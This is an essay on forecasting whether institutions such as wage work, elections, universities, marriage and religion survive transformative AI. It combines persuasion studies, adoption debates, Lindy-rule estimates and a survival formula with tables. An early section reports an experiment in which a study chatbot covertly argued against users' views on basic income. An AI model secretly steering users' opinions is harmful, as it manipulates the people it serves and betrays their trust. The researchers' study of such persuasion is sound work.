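Parents can change what their five-year-olds want, sometimes by pressure but often just by explaining the consequences or showing them something new. Children with Christian parents usually believe in God, and children with patriotic parents usually think well of their country. Young children also know too little to recognise a bad bargain, so the law protects them from some kinds of influence. If AI surpassed adults in capability by as much as adults surpass young children, it might change our preferences just as easily. Forecasters could then no longer assume that people will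 keep wanting human-made goods, or even other people's respect.

Experiments give some idea of how close we are to this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

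The team also gave people a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by about 7p per person, and AI increased them by 21p.

Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

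Among those the team surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) similarly found that AI persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements did. But participants in both studies had agreed to an experiment that showed them the persuasive message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

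In one experiment, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points in the second.

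The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% still never saw the argument. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations for them, or a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So the lack of chances only partly explains why covert persuasion had a smaller effect. Covert remarks also had to be brief and infrequent to avoid suspicion.

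Adults, then, do not seem to be in the position of five-year-olds yet. AI can out-argue experts, but the effects mostly fade, and people decide what they talk to it about. These results may not hold for the stronger models already available. The experiments also did not test parental influence, which works over many years and through control of much of what a child sees. Eight weeks of passing remarks about one policy is weak evidence about influence of that kind. Better evidence would come from comparing people who had relied on different companies' AIs for years. If their tastes, and not just their opinions on a few policies, had moved towards whatever suited the company whose AI they used, this condition would be failing.

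Until now, an ideology has needed living people to hold it and pass it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology might last much longer. This could affect religions and political movements even if no one tried to persuade anyone.

### When writing takes no effort

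Editors, employers and examiners often cannot judge quality quickly, so they use effort as a rough guide. Suppose a published paper is worth 200 hours of work to its author. A good researcher needs 100 hours to write a passable one and a poor researcher needs 300, so only the good researcher writes one. An editor can therefore take a submission fairly seriously before reading it. If AI cuts the time to five hours for both, both will submit, and the existence of a paper will no longer help the editor tell them apart.

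Scientists have already had to change a custom because of this. Many post papers on the website arXiv before a journal has reviewed them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced that from October each person could submit no more than two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv described the limit as a stopgap.

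The limit gives people a reason to be selective, as the effort of writing once did. Someone who can submit only two papers a month has a reason to choose the best two, even if each took only an afternoon to write. But the limit doesn't stop large numbers of people from each submitting one thin paper. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that total submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

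Universities have a similar problem with essays, which used to show that a student had at least read and thought about a subject. They can go back to having students defend their arguments aloud, as Oxford and Cambridge did before written examinations spread in the 18th and 19th centuries. Talking to students is still a good way to find out what they know, but it takes far more staff time, which will be hard to find at universities with tens of thousands of students. AI may therefore revive oral examinations at universities that have enough staff and force the rest to invent a new kind of assessment.

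### The case for slow change

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people greatly underestimate how long such changes take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects on society to unfold over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* breaks AI's development and adoption into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and organisations, laws and customs eventually change to make full use of them. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper give the example of language models, which companies used to build AI code editors, which some people now use to make simple apps. A later stage might be software that fits each user's needs exactly. Each stage has its own delays, and a more capable model does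 little to shorten the delays in the last stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although it is widely known that modernising it would save a great deal. The obstacles are regulation and the need for many organisations to change together, and better technology does not remove them. They also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

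On this view, advances in AI are not themselves evidence of rapid social change. The delays also give governments, companies and professions many chances to decide how to use AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the conditions that support old institutions will weaken slowly enough for people to find replacements, as arXiv is trying to do.

The employment figures from May 2026 fit this account, and so does the chatbot experiment, in which a persuasive technology had little effect because people seldom raised the subject. The growth in papers fits too. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI would lead people in highly competitive fields, such as scientific research, to produce more to keep up with each other, without much benefit to society.

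Other evidence from 2026 is less favourable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising result is mild evidence against this, since giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly harms anyone. Use has also grown quickly. The guide played down ChatGPT's early popularity by noting that it took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, but OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

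Some barriers to adoption have been easy to remove. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but add that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to select the right model automatically.

AI that can work alone might avoid more of these delays. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of AI agents had written an operating system for $916. A post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter criticised the report for leaving out the code and the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could make progress on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. A company has to reorganise its work to benefit much from a tool that assists its staff, but it may have less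 to reorganise if it can hand over a whole project. A new company can be built around agents from the start.

Slow adoption also protects an institution only from changes it has to make itself. arXiv had to change its rules because its *submitters* had adopted AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a similar problem with crime, since attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to approve a new tool. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts their account of jobs but disagrees with them here, arguing that AI keeps developing dangerous abilities that even its makers did not foresee.

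*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without resembling earlier technologies. The objection is right, and the comparison with electricity cannot settle the matter because electricity never threatened to replace human judgement. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise the opposite habit of treating AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. Arguments such as Restrepo's and Kulveit's have to name what an institution depends on and explain how AI would remove it, as both do, rather than just claim that AI is powerful.

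The two sides are mostly describing different periods, so they disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo describes where an economy ends up, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe the next few decades and say they do not know what comes afterwards. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. The delays they describe may matter more than anything AI can do in a ten-year forecast, but they matter much less in a hundred-year one, because a delay only postpones the loss of a supporting condition.

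### Early signs in five institutions

People can keep up a practice for decades after the reason for it has gone, so a forecaster who waits for an institution to shrink will usually notice the change too late. It is better to watch whether the conditions that support the institution still hold. The evidence also has to distinguish the effect of AI from other causes. Marriage rates in rich countries were falling long before chatbots were widely used, so a further fall would not show that AI was responsible. A faster fall among people who rely on AI for company than among otherwise similar people would be some evidence.

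The four conditions affect wage work most directly. Elections depend on them because governments need people, and universities depend on them because employers trust degrees and want graduates. Marriage and organised religion depend on them less, because spouses and congregations mainly want one another's company. These two institutions are more exposed to a change in what people want.

| Institution | Main support | Does AI touch it? | What would show it weakening |
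|---|---|---|---|
| Wage work | Employers need human labour | Yes, directly | Labour's share of income (about 60% in the United States) falls by a third or more and does not recover after a recession |
| Elections | Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police | Yes, once AI can replace most of these people | Taxes on wages become a minor source of revenue, AI takes over much of policing, and governments postpone elections without facing strikes or disobedience |
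| Universities | Employers trust degrees and need graduates | Yes, because AI can do coursework and much graduate work | Employers stop asking for degrees, and graduates no longer earn more than similar people without one |
| Marriage | Couples want companionship and help with raising children | Partly, because AI can provide company but cannot yet share the care of a child | Marriage declines faster among people who rely on AI companions than among similar people who do not |
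| Organised religion | Congregations provide company, comfort and shared ritual | Partly, because AI can explain scripture and give advice but cannot replace a congregation | Believers who turn to AI for guidance stop attending services, while they pray as often as before |

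## Combining a pattern's age with the chance of a break

Two kinds of evidence help predict whether an old institution will survive transformative AI, and they often conflict. The institution's age suggests that it will last, but the conditions it depends on may suggest that AI will end it. A forecaster has to combine the two to estimate the chance that it will still exist in 50 years.

The Lindy rule predicts that AI progress will continue, because that progress has a track record too. An ancient institution has a much longer record than a technology that is a few years old, but age alone doesn't settle whether the institution will persist.

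### The Lindy rule applied to AI

Scott Alexander made this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He replies to people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that every exponential trend eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster and then levels off. He agrees that AI progress must level off at some point, but points out that we can't tell from this when it will. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to steady, and energy forecasters have repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow the following year, but these trends mostly continued.

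Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. The Lindy rule should be the default for anyone who considers AI too mysterious for that. Most people date the current era of AI from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old and had an even chance of lasting another seven. The Pareto formula with α = 1 gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance of it ending within two years.

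The second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is about people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. Alexander therefore gives an even chance of an equally important invention within nine years. He gives a 25% chance of one within three years, since the chance of going that long without one is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was sixteen years old, so an advance on that scale has a 25% chance of arriving within about five years. Even people who are sure that AGI needs another such breakthrough should then take seriously the possibility that it will come by the early 2030s.

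The next paradigm might be harder to find than the last, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which tends to keep the gaps between advances roughly constant, and that AI will soon add more researchers. The wait also depends on how big an advance AGI needs. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots in 2022 and models that reason before answering in 2024. If AGI needs only another step as big as reasoning, the median wait is two years instead of nine.

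### Can a trend have an age?

A commenter in *The sigmoids won't save you*, a Hacker News forum discussion of the first essay, objected that the rule should not apply to trends because they are not static objects. The commenter did not elaborate, but I think the objection has some merit. A church can last another seven years by doing what it already does, but an exponential trend has to grow by a larger amount every year.

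The usual measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes. Time horizons have doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and another seven years at that pace would mean twelve more doublings, a 4,096-fold increase. If each doubling takes more chips, electricity and research than the last, the trend could become more likely to end as it gets older.

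The airspeed record, another of Alexander's examples, stopped rising in 1976 and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since. Engineers had kept raising it by switching to new kinds of engine, until nobody wanted to pay for the next one. By 1976 the record had been rising for about 70 years, so the Lindy estimate would have been another 70 years of increases.

AI progress may be a similar succession of technologies. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Such a product can look like a single exponential for a while. On this view, the trend lasted seven years because researchers found a new method as the old one reached its limits, and it will end if they stop finding new ones. When Ge and colleagues fitted one S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading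 models, it implied that growth had started to slow in June 2025.

Their general point is good, but the slowdown did not come. As Alexander notes, the first model released after their analysis was well above their curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar surprise. In January, Cotra extended the past trend, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated one model's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours. Ge and colleagues did say that they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

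The estimate also depends on when we start counting. Counting from the beginning of modern deep learning in 2010 gives an 11% chance that the trend ends within two years, and counting from the transformer in 2017 gives 18%. But Alexander says the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every three to four months since 2024, much faster than before. Counting from 2024 gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. The last change was a speed-up and the next one could be too, so we can't use the trend's age to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down.

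Even the date of that change is debatable. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a more gradual change, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

Other measures give different trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The projected lengths of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with other statistical models and gets different time horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

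So the 22% is not worth much as a precise figure. Alexander's argument is more useful as a challenge to people who apply the Lindy rule to institutions but assume that AI progress is about to stop.

### Two forecasts that cannot both come true

Mass office work is about 150 years old, so the Pareto formula gives it a 94% chance of lasting another ten years. The same formula gives a seven-year-old AI trend a 41% chance of lasting another ten. If ten more years of progress at this pace would end mass office work, the trend and office work cannot both last, and their chances can add up to at most 100%. The two forecasts add up to 135%, so they contradict each other. If the 41% is right, office work has at most a 59% chance.

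Someone might say that the older pattern should win, but the working horse was about 4,000 years older than the tractor that replaced it.

The two calculations contradict each other because each leaves out the other pattern. The 94% comes from a period in which AI could not do office work, so it is at best an estimate of how office work would fare if AI remained unable to do it. The forecaster also needs to estimate how office work would fare if AI progress continued, and how likely that progress is to continue.

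### Adding a new hazard to the formula

Call the chance from the Pareto formula L. Let q be the chance that AI brings a new hazard to the pattern, and h the chance per year that this hazard ends it. If AI brings no new hazard, the pattern survives the next y years with probability L. If AI does bring one, the pattern has to survive both the old hazards and the new one. The chance of surviving a constant hazard h for y years is e^(−hy), so the combined chance is L × e^(−hy), assuming the two kinds of hazard act independently. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

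L × ((1 − q) + q × e^(−hy))

For a 5,000-year-old pattern and a period of 50 years, L is 99%. Suppose q is 0.4 and h is 2% a year. If the new hazard applies, the pattern has a 37% chance of surviving it for 50 years, so the formula gives an overall chance of 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.37), or 74%. A 250-year-old pattern that AI does not affect has an 83% chance. With h at 2%, the younger pattern is more likely to survive whenever q is above about 0.25.

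These inputs are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The table gives the chance that a 5,000-year-old pattern lasts another 50 years.

| Chance of a new hazard (q) | h = 0.5% a year | h = 2% a year | h = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 49% | 26% |

Age matters much less than q. If the pattern turned out to be 10,000 years old instead of 5,000, the estimate would still round to 74%, whereas raising q from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower it to 68%. Once forecasters know a pattern is ancient, it is more useful to judge whether AI would remove its supports than to date it more exactly.

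The formula assumes that the new hazard acts throughout the 50 years. If it starts later, the y in e^(−hy) should be the number of years it acts, while L still covers the whole period. The formula also assumes that AI does not change the old hazards. If AI made wars or epidemics less common, for example, L would be too low for the institutions they threaten.

Uncertainty about h raises the chance of survival. Suppose the forecaster thinks h is equally likely to be zero or 4%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of surviving the new hazard rises from 37% to 57% (the average of 100% and 14%), and the 74% becomes 82%. Ord found the same effect for constant but unknown hazard rates. A forecaster who is very unsure of h should therefore calculate the chance of survival for several values of h and average those chances, instead of calculating it once from the average h.

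### Counting upheavals instead of years

The Pareto formula treats all years alike, so a thousand quiet years count for more than a century of revolutions. Since the worry is that AI will be an upheaval, it may be better to count the upheavals a pattern has survived. By Laplace's rule, a pattern that has survived n upheavals has a 1/(n + 2) chance of ending in the next one.

The desire for status has probably survived three upheavals: the spread of farming, the rise of cities and states, and industrialisation. This gives a one-in-five chance that the next upheaval ends it. If there is an 80% chance of such an upheaval in the next 50 years, the chance that the desire ends in that time is 16%. Based on its age alone, the chance would be a small fraction of 1%.

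Wage labour is about 3,800 years old, so the Pareto formula gives it a 99% chance of lasting another 50 years. But it began after farming and the first cities, so industrialisation is the only one of these three upheavals it has survived. Based on that one case, Laplace's rule gives it a one-in-three chance of ending in the next upheaval.

The difficulty is deciding which past upheavals are comparable to transformative AI.

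| Comparable upheavals a pattern has survived | Number | Chance that the next ends it |
|---|---|---|
| None, because people's work remained necessary in all of them | 0 | 50% |
| Farming and industrialisation | 2 | 25% |
| Farming, cities and states, industrialisation | 3 | 20% |
| Those three, plus ironworking, gunpowder, printing, electricity and computers | 8 | 10% |

When the past is no guide, the 50% comes only from Laplace's starting assumption that every survival rate is equally likely, so it isn't evidence about AI.

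Which row seems right depends on one's view of technological history. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that most disputes about AI's future are really about this. They distinguish "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, from "skeptics", who do not. They say the two camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technological progress follows.

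The third disagreement matters most here. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a transformationalist, thinks each technology follows an S-curve, with each new curve steeper than the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. If he is right, the next upheaval should be bigger than any before it, and an institution's past survival is weak evidence that it will last. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole is one large S-curve and that we may be near its middle. If Modis is right, the most rapid change could soon be behind us, and institutions that survived industrialisation have already passed a hard test.

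Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. In a "stagnation" world, innovations lag behind the bottlenecks that hold them back; in a "steady-state" world, they keep pace; and in a "singularity" world, they outpace the bottlenecks. Laplace's rule fits the steady-state world best, because the next upheaval would be much like earlier ones. In a singularity world, the count should be close to zero. In a stagnation world, there may be no transformative AI at all.

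They criticise both camps' curves. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. But they think transformationalists have the heavier burden, partly because transformationalists have to assume that history will go on working as it has. Someone who counts upheavals to show that an institution is safe makes the same assumption. If the pattern of history might change, neither past growth nor past survival is a reliable guide.

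Fisher and Severini's doubt that evidence can ever fully settle these questions now looks too pessimistic about AI's abilities. Williams reports that AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and that in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Whatever intelligence is, it no longer seems plausible that serious intellectual work has to be biological. But mathematical proofs are little evidence of whether elections or marriage will survive, so Fisher and Severini's argument is stronger there.

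### How likely is transformative AI?

In the formula, q is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period, multiplied by the chance that it threatens this particular pattern if it does arrive. Most published forecasts are about the first chance.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's median forecast for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away and about a one-in-five chance within five years. Interpolating between these figures gives a rough estimate of an 80% chance by 2076.

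The range is wide because informed people have disagreed for years, and Ord thinks nobody should be confident that their own view is right. Many of these people are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting powerful AI very soon, but in the forecast Ord quotes, he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work by 2028, and a 10% chance that this will take until after 2050.

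Some forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, had seemed most of a decade away earlier in the year. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel was impressed that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and thinks AI is even better suited to AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, which they can find by testing many ideas.

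In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a chance of about 20% that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone can produce this acceleration if the supply of chips stays fixed, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

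These differences matter a lot for a five-year forecast but little for a 50-year one. Suppose q is 0.4, h is 2%, and the new hazard starts in 2030, as Patel's date might suggest. A 5,000-year-old pattern then has a 75% chance of surviving to 2076. If the hazard starts in 2040 instead, the chance is 79%.

The second chance, that transformative AI threatens the pattern, makes a bigger difference. Suppose transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2076. A forecaster might say that, if it arrives, it has a 90% chance of threatening wage labour, since employers would no longer need people, but only a 25% chance of threatening marriage. That makes q 0.72 for wage labour and 0.2 for marriage. If h is 2% for both and marriage is 5,000 years old, wage labour has a 54% chance of lasting to 2076 and marriage an 86% chance. The 90% and 25% are guesses, which the early signs described in the previous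 section would help to revise.

### How much weight should the past get?

Detailed stories of upheaval have a poor record. Fisher and Severini mention the historian Henry Adams, who used the growth of coal mining to predict in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Someone who ignored both and predicted that ordinary life would go on would have done better. Detailed scenarios also tend to persuade people more than they should, because each added step makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen.

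Williams gives a more general reason for caution. People who expect superintelligence soon are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and events that extreme are very rare. A forecaster should start from a low probability and require strong evidence to raise it.

But people who rely on the past have recently predicted AI's abilities poorly. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to Williams, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI development up to 2026 held up surprisingly well.

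Forecasters have recently expected new AI abilities to arrive later than they did, whereas the failed predictions of upheaval were mostly about what machines would do to society, or about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. This suggests a fairly high chance that transformative AI arrives, but more caution about how quickly it would end a given institution.

The economist Tom Cunningham is usually cautious in this way, and irritates people by saying "this too will pass" and finding historical parallels. In *Taking AGI Literally*, he says such caution no longer seems possible for AI that can do every task a person can, including physical ones. Slow adoption would restrain growth less than one might expect. Suppose the economy's potential output doubled every year, and businesses closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output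 would be 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5% of the gap would be enough to double actual output within a year. This depends on potential output growing that fast, and land, energy or minerals would eventually limit it.

A forecaster who finds both sides partly convincing can average their estimates. Suppose a detailed scenario implies that q is 0.8 and the record of failed scenarios suggests 0.1. With h at 2%, a 5,000-year-old pattern has a 49% chance of surviving if q is 0.8 and a 93% chance if q is 0.1. Weighting the two equally gives 71%, the same result as putting the average q of 0.45 into the formula. A forecaster who trusts the record more could give its estimate three-quarters of the weight, which gives 82%.

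Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that it will go in a different direction. A sceptic who accepts this should use a low h or a late start instead of setting q close to zero. With q at 0.8 and h at 0.5%, an ancient pattern has an 81% chance of lasting 50 years and a 67% chance of lasting 100.
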